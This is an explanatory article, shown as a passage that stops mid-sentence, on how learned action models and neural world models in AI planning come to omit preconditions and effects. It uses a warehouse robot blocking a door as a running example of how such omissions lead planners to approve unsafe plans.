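# Missing effects in learned action models and the unsafe plans that follow

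## What an action model says and what it can leave out

In artificial intelligence, an action model lists the actions an agent can take, the conditions each action requires and the changes it causes. A planner is a program that takes an action model, a description of the current situation and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. For decades engineers wrote action models by hand, which Aineto and Scala (2024) describe in *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* as one of the main bottlenecks in applying model-based reasoning. Programs can now learn the models from records of past behaviour, and language models can write them. Models from any of these sources can be incomplete. The planner relies entirely on the model, so if the model omits a harmful effect, the planner can approve a plan that causes it.

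### How a planner uses the model

The simplest planners treat a state of the world as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are facts it makes true or false. A sequence of actions is a plan if each action's preconditions hold when the agent takes it and the goal holds at the end.

A textbook section, artint.info's *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, uses the example of a delivery robot. Five features define 64 possible states: which of four places the robot is in, whether it has coffee, whether it has mail, whether mail is waiting, and whether someone called Sam wants coffee. Picking up coffee has two preconditions (the robot is at the coffee shop and has no coffee) and one effect (it has coffee). To deliver coffee, the robot must be in Sam's office with coffee; afterwards the robot has none and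 Sam no longer wants any. If the robot starts in the office and the goal is that Sam not want coffee, a planner can find a four-step plan: move to the shop, pick up coffee, move back, and deliver it.

To predict the state after an action, the planner removes the facts that the action makes false and adds the ones it makes true. Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *AI Planning*, write this as

$$s' = (s \setminus \mathrm{del}(a)) \cup \mathrm{add}(a)$$

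where $s$ is the state before action $a$ and $s'$ the state after it. Everything else carries over. The textbook's name for this rule is the STRIPS assumption, after the planner in Shakey, one of the first robots to use AI: any feature that the effects do not mention keeps its old value. A related convention, the closed-world assumption, applies to the states themselves. Any fact that is absent from a state counts as false.

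These conventions keep models short, but they turn an omission into a false prediction. Under the STRIPS assumption, the planner uses the old value whenever the model omits an effect. If the value were left blank instead, a designer could make the planner stop or go and look. In an example from artint.info, the robot keeps its coffee unless it delivers it. As artint.info points out, this implies, without stating it, that the robot cannot drop, drink or lose the coffee, and that nobody can steal it.

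### The pallet and the door

Suppose a warehouse robot has an action store(pallet, door), which puts a pallet down in the space beside a door. The action has two true effects, stored(pallet) and blocked(door). The task is to store the pallet and leave the door clear, so the goal is stored(pallet) and not blocked(door).

With the true model, the planner computes that store(pallet, door) would leave half of the goal unmet. It discards that one-step plan and either finds another, perhaps using a space farther from the door, or reports that there is none. If blocked(door) is missing from the list of effects, the planner predicts a final state with a stored pallet and a clear door, because the door was clear before and no listed effect changes that. It then returns the one-step plan as a success. The planner did check the part of the goal about the door, but it used a wrong prediction.

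Planning languages usually describe actions with parameters, such as "pallet" and "door", which the planner fills in with particular objects. Leaving one effect out of an action's description therefore makes the model wrong for every pallet at every door in the building.

The same robot can illustrate three other omissions besides the missing effect:

| Missing from the model | In reality | In the model | Result |
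|---|---|---|---|
| A precondition | The floor must bear the pallet's weight | Nothing about the floor | The planner sends heavy pallets to weak floors |
| An effect | Storing the pallet blocks the door | Only stored(pallet) | The planner predicts a clear door |
| A condition | Only wide pallets block the door | The door never blocks, or always does | The prediction is wrong for some pallets |
| A variable | Doors can be blocked or clear | No symbol for a blocked door | Neither a prediction nor a goal can mention it |

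When a precondition is missing, the planner may schedule an action that the robot cannot carry out. The model doesn't cover what happens then, because its listed effects apply only when the action is possible. The robot might halt with an error message, or the pallet might break through the floor.

A wide pallet blocking the door is an example of a conditional effect, which occurs only if some further fact holds. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) writes such an effect as a pair $\langle c, e \rangle$, meaning that if $c$ holds when the agent acts, $e$ holds afterwards. Its example is a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. For the robot, $c$ is wide(pallet) and $e$ is blocked(door). A model learned only from narrow pallets would have no blocking effect, and its predictions would be correct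 until a wide pallet arrived. A model learned only from wide pallets would have the opposite error. It would predict that every pallet blocks the door, so the planner would avoid putting narrow pallets where they would do no harm, which wastes space but keeps the door clear.

Basic STRIPS can't directly express a condition of this kind, though a modeller can split the action into one version for wide pallets and one for narrow ones. Richer planning languages can express it, and researchers are still working on how to learn models that include it. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (2026) presents one such learner, OHCAM.

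A missing variable is a more basic problem than a missing effect. Anyone who notices a missing effect can add it if the vocabulary has a symbol for it. If there is no symbol for a blocked door, no list of effects can include one, and no amount of data in that vocabulary will show one. Nobody can write "leave the door clear" as a goal either, so the planner receives only the other half of the task, "store the pallet". *Learning Lifted Action Models from Unsupervised Visual Traces* (2026) accordingly treats inventing a vocabulary sufficient for planning as a separate job from learning the action model.

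The data sometimes suggest that a variable is missing. Suppose the robot drove through the door yesterday but fails today, although its vocabulary describes the two states identically. Aineto and Scala's algorithm keeps track of every model consistent with its examples, and no model is consistent with both of these. Either the data are noisy or the true model lies outside the space the learner is searching. But if no robot tries the door while the data are being collected, the records are consistent and the learner has no evidence that a variable is missing.

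### Three older problems

People who wrote action models in formal logic encountered these gaps long before anyone learned such models from data. Ginsberg and Smith's *Reasoning About Action II* describes three problems together.

The frame problem, credited to John McCarthy, is the difficulty of stating everything that does not change when an agent acts. In ordinary logic, nothing persists by default. The designer of the coffee robot would need one statement that moving leaves the mail where it was, another that moving does not affect whether Sam wants coffee, and so on, up to thirty statements for six actions and five features. The STRIPS assumption makes these statements unnecessary by presuming that everything stays the same unless the action's description lists a change. For the same reason, the warehouse door stays clear in the model even if it is blocked in reality.

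The ramification problem (Finger's term) concerns the changes an action causes indirectly, which no one can reasonably be expected to record in full. Winslett (1988), in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, describes it as the dual of the frame problem. Ginsberg and Smith give an example similar to the blocked door. A living room has two ventilation ducts, and the only listed effect of moving an object is its new location. General constraints supply the other effects. An object on a duct blocks it, and the room becomes stuffy when both ducts are blocked. A plant already stands on one duct, so putting a chest on the other makes the room stuffy, although no action lists stuffiness as an effect. A model can handle blocked(door) in the same way, through a constraint that a pallet beside a door blocks it. If the model omits that constraint, the effect is missing too.

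The qualification problem concerns preconditions. McCarthy, in *Circumscription*, explains it with the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken and must fit each other, and someone can always think of another requirement. McCarthy proposed a rule by which a program concludes that nothing prevents the boat's use unless the known facts imply an obstacle. This inference is fair in a puzzle, because by convention nothing exists beyond what the puzzle mentions. At a real river, McCarthy considered it a conjecture, and a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on it. A planner with a closed model treats the warehouse like the puzzle, assuming that nothing exists there beyond what the model mentions.

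Ginsberg and Smith divide the qualification problem into three cases: the language may be too poor to express a qualification, the list of qualifications may be too long to write, or the list may take too long to check. They work on the last two and explicitly set the first aside. The same distinction separates a missing variable, which leaves the model's language unable to express a condition, from a missing precondition, which the language could express but the model omits.

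Preconditions and effects are harder to tell apart than they look in the notation. Two objects cannot be in the same place, but that constraint alone does not determine whether a block in the way stops a robot arm or gets knocked aside. Similarly, if a weak warehouse floor stops the robot from storing the pallet, the model is missing a precondition, but if the robot stores the pallet and the floor cracks, the model is missing an effect.

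The qualification and ramification problems still affect deployed agents. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) lists both among the reasons why these agents reason with models that lack relevant details.

### The counterpart in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning describes the same situation with probabilities and rewards. A transition function $T(s, a, s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function assigns a number to each such step. A policy specifies an action for every state, and its value is the expected total reward. Chen and colleagues show that classical planning is the special case in which $T$ is 1 for the state that the effects produce and 0 for every other state.

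In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent does not know $T$, so it trains a predictor $\hat{T}$, called a world model, on recorded transitions. This predictor is often a neural network. The agent then uses $\hat{T}$ either to search for good action sequences or to generate trajectories for training a policy.

There is no blank here either. The probabilities over next states must sum to one, so a world model that has not picked up the blocking effect puts its probability on states where the door is clear. To see what this does, suppose that storing the pallet earns 10, blocking the door costs 100, and storing the pallet there always blocks the door. The true value of the action is −90. If $\hat{T}$ gives blocking a probability of 1%, the value inside the model is 10 − 1 = 9, and the action looks worth taking. (An optimizer that compares many behaviours tends to pick out errors like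 this one, which is known as model exploitation.)

Some methods keep costs separate from rewards, which makes it harder to trade safety for reward. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), improves performance subject to a safety constraint, and an extension of it learns directly from costs on trajectories simulated in a learned model. Separating costs from rewards does not by itself restore a missing effect. If the model omits the fact that an action blocks a door, the door stays clear in the simulated trajectory, which then includes no cost for blocking it.

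### Not knowing an effect and not counting it

So far, the goal has required a clear door, and the planner has wrongly predicted that the door would be clear. The door can also end up blocked when the model is perfect. If the model includes both true effects but the goal is only stored(pallet), the planner correctly predicts that the door will be blocked. It still approves the plan because the goal doesn't require a clear door.

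Saisubramanian and colleagues define negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones, which covers both situations. They do note the difference, explaining that a robot may observe the scratch it made on a wall but have no information that scratches are undesirable. Their example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians is of this second sort, since driving fast through puddles minimizes travel time and the model doesn't account for how undesirable splashing is. Their example from Boston is a gap in knowledge. Self-driving cars there stopped for seagulls standing in the street. The cars' objective of not running into obstacles was fine, but they had no information that edging forward would startle the birds away.

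The two faults need different repairs, and the predicted final state usually shows which fault is present. If it contains blocked(door), the objective is at fault, and adding a goal or a penalty will help. If it doesn't, the model is missing the effect, and a penalty will do nothing because the event that should trigger it never occurs in the model. If the vocabulary has no symbol for a blocked door, someone has to add one before either repair is possible.

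Even a goal that mentions the door may not keep it clear throughout the plan. "Leave the door clear" is what artint.info calls an achievement goal, which has to hold only in the final state, so a plan that blocks the door for an hour and then moves the pallet satisfies it. If the door is a fire exit, the planner needs a maintenance goal, which must hold in every state.

### Safe and complete models

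Researchers who learn action models use the word "safe" in a narrow sense. In the definition of Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, a model $M$ is safe with respect to the real model $M^*$ if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

$$\mathrm{pre}_M(a) \subseteq s \;\rightarrow\; \big(\mathrm{pre}_{M^*}(a) \subseteq s \;\wedge\; a_M(s) = a_{M^*}(s)\big)$$

where $a_M(s)$ is the state that $M$ predicts. In words: whenever the model allows an action, the action is really possible and leads to exactly the predicted state. Every plan made with a safe model therefore works in reality.

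Aineto and Scala call this property soundness and also define its converse, completeness. Let $\mathcal{T}_M$ be the set of all transitions (state, action, next state) that a model allows. A safe model has $\mathcal{T}_M \subseteq \mathcal{T}_{M^*}$, and a complete model has $\mathcal{T}_M \supseteq \mathcal{T}_{M^*}$. A complete model allows every plan that works in reality, and perhaps others that don't, so if it yields no plan for a goal, none exists.

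Dropping the precondition about the floor adds false transitions and removes no true ones, so the model is still complete but no longer safe. Dropping the effect blocked(door) makes the model neither safe nor complete, because whenever the door starts out clear, the model includes a false transition and lacks the true one. A planner using this model to barricade the door would not find the action that does it.

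A model that requires every fact and its negation as preconditions is trivially safe, because it never allows any action. The interesting question is how much a model can allow and still be safe. In *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, Stern and Juba (2017) showed how to learn a conservative model whose plans are guaranteed to work, although sometimes it finds no plan where one exists.

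A safe model can still lead to harmful plans. The true model of the warehouse is safe by definition, but if the goal is only stored(pallet), the planner can still produce a plan that blocks the door. Mordoch and colleagues acknowledge that other fields use "safe" differently. In reinforcement learning, it often means keeping some safety measure above a threshold. They defend their usage partly by arguing that a safe model lets a planner enforce such requirements during planning, with an assurance that they will also hold during execution.

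That assurance covers only the facts in the model's vocabulary. The definition compares two states fact by fact. If no fact describes blocked doors, a model that lists only stored(pallet) as an effect can meet the definition, as long as no other action in the model depends on the door. Juba and colleagues assume that the agent observes every fact and that actions have deterministic effects. They consider this reasonable for video games and places with reliable sensors, such as warehouses designed for robots. Whether the facts in such a warehouse include blocked doors depends on what its designers chose to have the sensors record.

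## How symbolic learners come to omit preconditions and effects

Learning a STRIPS model is easy when the log contains every fact before and after every action. As Aineto, Jiménez and Onaindia explain in *Learning Strips Action Models with Classical Planning* (2018), the learner compares the states before and after each action. Facts that changed become effects, and facts that held before every recorded use of the action become preconditions. The learner then replaces particular objects with parameters.

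In the warehouse, a learner using this rule finds the effect blocked(door) once the log includes a single case of a pallet being set down beside a clear door. But real logs often lack some facts, contain sensor errors, or list actions without states. Learners handle these problems by making assumptions, and each assumption makes some omissions more likely than others.

### What the learners observe

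*A Review on Learning Planning Action Models for Socio-Communicative HRI* (Arora, Fiorino and colleagues, 2016) sorts the older systems by how much of the state they observe, whether actions have chance effects, and whether the log contains errors. It places ARMS (2007) among the learners that observe only part of the state. ARMS turns example plans into weighted constraints on the possible preconditions and effects, then looks for a model that satisfies as much of their total weight as possible. That model can omit an effect with little support in the plans in favor of a more frequent pattern.

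Aineto and colleagues' method can learn from even less, using only the initial and final state of each plan, without the actions in between. It turns learning into a planning problem in which every action starts with all possible preconditions and no effects. The planner can remove preconditions and add effects until the model leads from each initial state to the matching final state. Many models can meet this condition. If the robot blocks a door with a pallet and later moves the pallet away, the door is clear in both recorded states, so a model in which pallets never block doors fits as well as the true one. FAMA, which the same group published a year later, extends the approach to partly recorded trajectories.

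LOCM uses only action names and arguments, and infers facts from the order in which actions involve each object. It cannot learn preconditions about facts that never change, such as the strength of a floor. Two later systems by Lamanna and colleagues deal with gaps in the log differently. OLAM (2021) chooses and tries actions, so it also observes failures, while NOLAM (2024) uses probabilities to allow for sensor errors.

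SIFT takes the same input as LOCM, but it provably learns a model equivalent to the true one if the action sequences are varied enough. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information About Actions* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) describes how SIFT constructs its own facts. Each hypothesis is a possible fact about one or more objects, together with the actions that change it and the argument positions those objects occupy. SIFT keeps the hypotheses that are consistent with every sequence. For a robot on a grid, one of these is a fact about a cell that changes whenever the cell is the first or second argument of "move", which corresponds to whether the robot is in that cell.

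For this to work, the log has to name every object whose facts change. If it lists store(pallet) and leaves out the door, SIFT cannot build a fact about doors. The newer algorithms SIFT+ and SYNTH+ can infer some objects that the log doesn't name. In a package delivery domain, SIFT+ needs the log to name only the cell the robot moves to and the package it picks up. If the log contains only bare commands such as "right" and "pick", SYNTH+ also needs to observe the robot's position, the grid layout and any package in the robot's cell.

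Jansen, Gösgens and Geffner (2025), in *Learning Lifted Action Models From Traces of Incomplete Actions and States*, give an example of a precondition that an incomplete log can hide. An action moves a package from one truck to another when both trucks are at the same location. The action doesn't change the trucks' location, so a learner that identifies objects by the facts that changed cannot recover the location unless it is named in the log. Without the same-location precondition in its model, a planner could move a package between trucks in different cities. The paper's algorithm, SYNTH, searches for preconditions that identify the unnamed object, but it needs a full record of the facts in its vocabulary.

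Some recent learners use neural networks and still produce a STRIPS model at the end:

- Reiter, Gebler and Geffner (2026), in *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning*, present DIAS, which learns from complete states and bare action names. It has to work out which objects each action involved.
- Ajith and Chamzas (2026), in *STRIPS-WM*, start from images taken before and after each action. Their system has to invent the facts as well as the preconditions and effects.
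- Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, train transformers, the type of network behind language models, on action sequences with a label for each action that says whether it was possible. They then extract a STRIPS model from the trained network.

### Effects that were already true

A learner that infers effects from changes in state misses an effect if the fact was already true before every recorded use of the action. Suppose a broken crate was blocking the door throughout the week the log covers. The door was blocked both before and after each use of store(pallet, door), so the learner doesn't include blocking the door among the action's effects.

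Whether this omission does harm depends on which preconditions the learner keeps. A learner that keeps every fact that held before every observed use of the action will make "the door is blocked" a precondition. Its model is useless at clear doors, but it makes no false predictions about them. If the learner drops this precondition, its model will allow the robot to store pallets at clear doors and will predict that the doors stay clear.

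SIFT and SYNTH rule the problem out by assuming that no action adds a fact that is already true or deletes one that is already false. Many real actions break this rule. For example, a robot can put a second pallet beside a door that is already blocked. By SIFT's logic, two such actions in a row would contradict the hypothesis that "store" makes a door blocked, so SIFT would discard that fact. It could still learn that a particular pallet is beside a particular door, but its vocabulary would lack the variable for a blocked door as well as the effect of "store" on it.

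DIAS encountered actions of this kind in Satellite, a benchmark about pointing instruments and taking images. In the training data, 78% of the image-taking steps and 11% of the calibration steps changed nothing because their effects already held. DIAS applies an action's effects only if the preconditions hold, so a failed precondition can also account for an unchanged state. It therefore learned that an instrument must be uncalibrated before the robot can calibrate it. Even when the data named every argument, the models from all ten runs made no false predictions but left out some real transitions. When Reiter and colleagues altered the domain so that every step changed something, with every argument still named, DIAS learned it correctly in all ten runs.

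### Logs that contain only successes

Most logs contain only actions that worked. If an action worked without a fact, that fact is not a precondition, but successes can never show that a fact is required. Ajith and Chamzas note that a model with no preconditions at all is consistent with every success in the log. Something other than the data must therefore make the learner keep preconditions, and two of the 2026 papers report what happened when the researchers removed it.

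DIAS trains with three losses. The main loss penalizes wrong predictions of the next state. Of the two auxiliary losses, one favours few effects and the other favours as many preconditions as the recorded transitions allow. Reiter and colleagues removed these losses in turn and trained each version five times on 14 benchmark domains, using action names only. They tested the learned models on larger problems than those used in training. Here, a run is sound if the test found no false successor states, and complete if it found no true ones missing.

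| Version of DIAS | Sound runs (of 70) | Complete runs (of 70) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | 59 | 62 | 56 |
| No precondition loss | 12 | 64 | 12 |
| No effect loss | 49 | 58 | 43 |
| Neither auxiliary loss | 7 | 63 | 7 |

Without the precondition loss, the models still allowed nearly every possible action, but also many impossible ones. The training data were the same, so the drop from 59 sound runs to 12 comes from the learner's bias alone. Training the network to predict the next state did little to make it learn when an action is impossible, since the data contained no impossible actions.

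The precondition loss also has a drawback. Across all the domains, the learned models averaged about 915 preconditions requiring some changeable fact to be false, compared with eight in the original models. Most of these are harmless because they always hold when the action is possible. In one Logistics run, though, every city in the training problem had a second non-airport location, and DIAS learned that a vehicle can unload a package only in such a city.

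STRIPS-WM uses a different bias. A neural network first groups the images into states. A constraint solver then assigns each state a list of invented true-or-false facts and gives each action preconditions and effects that explain the recorded transitions. To keep the preconditions from being empty, the solver treats the lack of any record of an action in a state as evidence that the action is impossible there, though it can make exceptions for a penalty.

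Ajith and Chamzas removed the negative evidence in two versions of a table-setting task, one simulated and one with real images. The simulated version has five objects, seven places to put them, 70 actions and 101 recorded states.

| | Simulated table | Real images |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded state-action pairs allowed, with negative evidence | 9 | 13 |
| The same, without negative evidence | 6,864 | 6,893 |
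| Distinct states in the model, with negative evidence | 101 | 71 |
| The same, without negative evidence | 2 | 2 |

Both models without negative evidence reproduced every recorded transition exactly, but planning success was 0%. On the simulated table, the model allowed at least 97% of the 7,070 possible state-action pairs. The invented vocabulary also distinguished only two states, because two were enough to explain the successes. Ajith and Chamzas then required at least as many distinct states as the true task has, but the number of allowed pairs did not change and planning remained poor.

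An unrecorded action may still be possible. In one example from the simulated table, four actions would have been enough to rearrange the objects, but they pass through an arrangement that never occurred in the data. The shortest route through the recorded transitions takes 20 actions. Treating gaps in the log as failures can therefore add false preconditions, which rule out good plans. It also leaves some false predictions in place. With this negative evidence, the model still fitted all the recorded transitions on the simulated table, but a growing share of its plans failed as the tasks got longer.

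### Noise and effects that occur only sometimes

If one sensor error makes a true precondition look false during a successful action, the simple rule permanently drops that precondition. Reiter and colleagues tested DIAS on noisy data by flipping randomly chosen facts, between one and eight per transition on average. In four domains, including Logistics, every run that failed at up to four flips was unsound, though most were complete. Reiter and colleagues think DIAS dropped preconditions that the noise had made look false in a few percent of an action's transitions. More data did not solve this in Logistics, where no run at two flips was sound with anywhere from 20 to 2,000 transitions per action.

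Noise can also cause the opposite error. In Gripper, Miconic and Visitall, every run with up to four flips was sound, and the runs that failed did so because they left out real transitions.

Learners that expect noise use thresholds or votes, which can remove real effects. To extract a model from one of their networks, a fairly standard transformer with a modified attention mechanism, Núñez-Molina and colleagues first reconstruct the states. After each step of a sequence, they query the network about a set of test actions, each possible only if a certain fact holds. They count a fact as a precondition of an action if it held before at least 95% of the action's uses. To identify effects, they take a vote on whether the action made the fact true, made it false, or left it unchanged.

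This worked well on their benchmarks, where most of the extracted models solved every test problem. But a majority vote can miss a real effect. If the door was already blocked in 60 of 100 uses of store(pallet, door), and the pallet blocked a clear door in the other 40, "unchanged" wins the vote by 60 to 40 and the model has no blocking effect. The door was blocked before only 60% of the uses, so this doesn't become a precondition either. The model therefore allows the robot to put pallets beside clear doors and predicts that the doors stay clear, although all 40 relevant cases contradict it.

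A majority vote also omits conditional effects that are uncommon. If only wide pallets block doors and one pallet in ten is wide, "unchanged" gets 90% of the votes. Basic STRIPS cannot express the condition, so the learned action must have the effect either always or never, and the majority rule selects "never" however serious the effect is.

Other defences against noise have a similar weakness. For noisy data, DIAS limits how much any single fact can add to the loss, so that one wrong reading cannot outweigh the transitions that agree with the prediction. The limit also reduces the influence of a rare but real effect, because such a learner treats it like a wrong reading. Reiter and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, because they tested only domains without conditional effects.

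### Limits of the model language

A learner can also omit preconditions because it cannot express them. L1, an algorithm by Balyo and colleagues (2024) that learns from the same kind of data as DIAS, cannot express a precondition about an object that appears in none of the action's effects. Its developers ran it on one training sequence for each of 13 domains, and Reiter and colleagues scored the results. L1 learned six domains perfectly. In the other seven, it generated every true successor state but also false ones, because preconditions were missing. In Spanner, a domain about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, only 9% of the successor states it generated were true.

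A richer language for effects does not fix this by itself. Reiter and colleagues replaced the STRIPS effects in DIAS with a small neural network that can make an effect depend on the current state, as conditional effects do. This version learned an exact model in 82 of 140 runs, compared with 110 for DIAS. In Spanner it again produced all the true successor states, but only 21% of the states it generated were real. It could describe effects more flexibly, but it still lacked preconditions that limit when an action is possible.

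### The preference for small models

When several models fit the data, most learners select the smaller one. STRIPS-WM ranks candidates first by fewest errors on recorded transitions, then by fewest exceptions to the negative evidence, then by fewest effects, and finally by fewest preconditions. Ajith and Chamzas favor few effects because an action usually changes only a few of the facts that matter for a task.

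This preference seems to do little harm when the data are clean and all facts are visible. In the main DIAS experiment, 469 of the 470 learned actions had the same number of effects as the originals, and removing the effect loss made the results worse. DIAS prioritizes reducing prediction errors, so the network is penalized for dropping an effect that the data clearly show. On these benchmarks, missing preconditions are much more common than missing effects.

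Preferring small models is riskier when the learner also chooses the vocabulary. Ajith and Chamzas use the fewest facts that let the solver explain the data well. They want two situations to count as the same state if the same actions are possible in both, lead to the same outcomes and satisfy the same goals. If no recorded action or goal depends on whether a door is clear, this criterion does not require the learner to distinguish a clear door from a blocked one.

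Once the learner has merged two states, later stages cannot separate them. LatPlan, an older system that Ajith and Chamzas adapted for comparison, represented the 16 states of a block-stacking task as only 13. When they passed LatPlan's states to their own solver, successful plans rose from 67 to 113 out of 600. The solver had learned better preconditions and effects, but it could not separate the states that LatPlan had merged.

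Ajith and Chamzas also ran their model on a simulated robot arm that could drop or misplace objects. If a failed grasp left the objects in an arrangement the model could represent, the robot could take a new image and plan again. Sometimes an object landed between two of the marked places. The model had no state for that, and the system could not recover.

### What the measures can miss

Researchers evaluate learned models with precision and recall:

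$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the correct items in the learned model, $FP$ counts the false items in it, and $FN$ counts the true items it lacks. The items can be single preconditions and effects, actions that are possible in a given state, or successor states. Some researchers instead count how many of the planner's plans work in the true domain.

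| What is measured | A missing precondition | A missing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of preconditions and effects | Lowers the recall of preconditions | Lowers the recall of effects |
| Possible actions in a given state | Can lower precision | Changes nothing |
| Successor states | Can lower precision | Can lower precision and recall |
| Plans that work | Counts only if a plan relies on the error | Counts only if it spoils a later step or the goal |

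Comparing lists is simple, but it gives every entry the same weight and lowers the score for harmless additions. The original versions of the DIAS domains have 175 preconditions in total, and the learned versions have about 2,260. By this measure, the learned versions' precision could be at most about 8%, although 110 of the 140 runs produced models that behaved exactly like the original in the tests.

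Successor states are a better basis for measuring precision and recall because they depend on what the model predicts, but the average score can still be high when an important effect is missing. Suppose a test contains 1,000 single steps, and in 20 of them the robot puts a pallet beside a clear door, which blocks it. A model that lacks only this blocking effect gets the other 980 steps right, so its precision and recall are both 0.98, even though it is wrong in all 20 cases where the effect matters.

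The Satellite results have the same pattern. With action names only, DIAS reached an average precision of 0.98 and an average recall of 0.99, but none of its ten models was sound or complete. Reiter and colleagues report the number of perfect runs next to the averages, so readers can see the problem.

High accuracy on recorded sequences does not guarantee good plans either. Núñez-Molina and colleagues also built a transformer whose parameters directly represent preconditions and effects. They counted a sequence as correct only if the network's output was correct for every action in it. In one version of Logistics, with five cities and 100 possible starting states, the network got 98.9% of the training sequences right and 85.1% of the longer test sequences. A planner using the extracted models produced a working plan for only 38% of the problems, a plan containing an impossible action for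 34%, and no plan for 28%. These figures are averages over three runs. The run with the best training accuracy, 99.9%, led to working plans for 37% of the problems.

Núñez-Molina and colleagues trace the impossible actions to models that allow an action where the true domain does not. A missing precondition causes this, and a missing effect earlier in the plan can too. For example, if the model omits that loading a package removes it from the depot, the planner can have a second truck load the same package there. When the planner finds no plan, it is often because the model forbids an action the planner needs. The few failures of their more standard transformer were all failures to find a plan, as one would expect if the 95% rule sometimes turns a common circumstance into a precondition.

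Counting successful plans also misses some errors. A plan passes if it runs to the end and reaches the goal, so a wrong prediction about something the goal leaves out, such as whether a fire exit is blocked, doesn't lower the model's score. None of these measures can detect a change for which the reference model has no symbol.

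## How neural world models and language models omit effects

A person reading a STRIPS model can notice that blocked(door) is missing from an action's list of effects. A neural world model has no such list. It omits the effect if it still predicts a clear door in situations where the action blocks the door, and the only way to find out is to test it in those situations. A language model can write an action model that people can read, or it can predict what an action will do directly.

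### Rare effects in an averaged loss

Developers usually train a world model to make its average prediction error over the recorded transitions as small as possible. For $N$ transitions and states made up of $D$ numbers, a common measure is the mean squared error:

$$L = \frac{1}{ND}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\left(\hat{s}'_{ij} - s'_{ij}\right)^2$$

Suppose the warehouse robot's state is a camera image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. A blocked door changes 20 pixels from 0 to 1, and the robot blocks a door in one transition out of 1,000. Always predicting a clear door adds 20/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.000002 to a network's loss. If camera noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel, it adds 0.0001, which no network can remove. Leaving out the blocked door raises the loss by only 2%, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary variation between training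 runs.

The loss weights an effect by how often it occurs and how many pixels it changes, not by how much harm it does, so blocking a fire exit counts the same as blocking a broom cupboard. Developers can give the door's pixels extra weight or record more examples of blocked doors, but only if they already know that doors matter.

A network also averages over cases it can't tell apart. If one pallet in ten is wide enough to block the door, and the network hasn't learned to recognize wide pallets, its squared error is lowest when it predicts a brightness of 0.1 for the door's pixels. A planner that counts a door as blocked above 0.5 will treat this door as clear. Some symbolic learners use a majority vote, which has the same result.

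Most clicks in office software change only a small part of the screen, but these small changes are often important. In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) present a world model for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. They argue that a network trained to predict every pixel wastes capacity on the unchanged parts of the screen and gives too little weight to the part the action changes. In their model, one network therefore writes a short description of the change, and a second network edits the current screenshot to match.

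The second network is supposed to change only what the description mentions, so whatever the description omits keeps its old appearance, as under the STRIPS assumption. Guan and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the descriptions with reference descriptions based on the real screenshots before and after each action. The descriptions scored 0.60 out of 1 before training and 0.69 after, so many were still incomplete or wrong.

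Predicting screenshots also limits which effects a model can represent. If deleting a column in Excel breaks a formula on another sheet, the visible sheet may still look correct, and then even a perfect prediction of the next screenshot would omit the broken formula.

### What a compressed state keeps

Many world models first compress each observation into a shorter list of numbers, called a latent state, and then predict how those numbers change. If the latent state is too small to hold every detail, training tends to keep the details that reduce the loss most. Encoding whether a door is blocked reduces the loss very little if the door is rarely blocked, so the encoder (the network that does the compressing) may give clear and blocked doors the same latent state. The model then can't tell whether the door is blocked, even though the camera recorded it in every image.

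Some world models aren't trained to reproduce observations. MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, trains its model to predict rewards, the values of positions and its own choice of moves. Guan and colleagues group it with other latent models built for planning and value prediction. A model is called value-equivalent if it gives the same values as the real environment, regardless of what else it omits.

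To see what such a model can omit, take two observations $o_1$ and $o_2$ that differ only in whether the door is clear. Suppose that for every sequence of actions, the expected reward $r_k$ at every step $k$ is the same from both:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_k \mid o_1, a_1, \dots, a_k] = \mathbb{E}[r_k \mid o_2, a_1, \dots, a_k]$$

The encoder can then give both observations the same latent state and still predict every reward and value correctly. In the warehouse, this happens if the robot earns 10 for each stored pallet and never needs the door itself. People may need the door in a fire, but the reward doesn't cover that. Ajith and Chamzas's symbolic system can omit the door in a similar way.

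This does no harm in chess, because the reward covers everything the player is trying to achieve, but it makes the warehouse model hard to reuse. If the owner later adds a penalty of 100 for blocking the door, the planner can't determine when to apply it.

If the penalty had been part of the reward from the start, training on rewards might have worked better than training on images. A model that misses a penalty of 100 in one transition out of 1,000 adds 10 to the mean squared error of its reward predictions, as much as if it were wrong by about 3 in every transition. Training on rewards helps only if the robot blocks some doors while collecting data and someone thought to penalize the harm.

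### A planner that rejects unsafe predictions

In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) measured how errors in learned world models affect safety. The experiment used seven synthetic causal systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20. Each variable's next value depends on a few other variables plus noise. An action sets a variable to a chosen value, and the change spreads to other variables over the following steps. The models learned from 10,000 recorded steps, about half of which included a random action on one variable.

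The planner receives six candidate actions and simulates each one three steps ahead. It rejects any action that it predicts will push a safety variable over a limit, then picks the remaining action with the best predicted result for a goal variable. If it rejects all six, it takes no action. Madapathi used the variable with the most direct and indirect causes as the safety variable, so the planner usually had to predict indirect effects, like the stuffy room in Ginsberg and Smith's example.

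Some systems are harder than others, so Madapathi compared each planner's violation rate $v$ with two reference planners:

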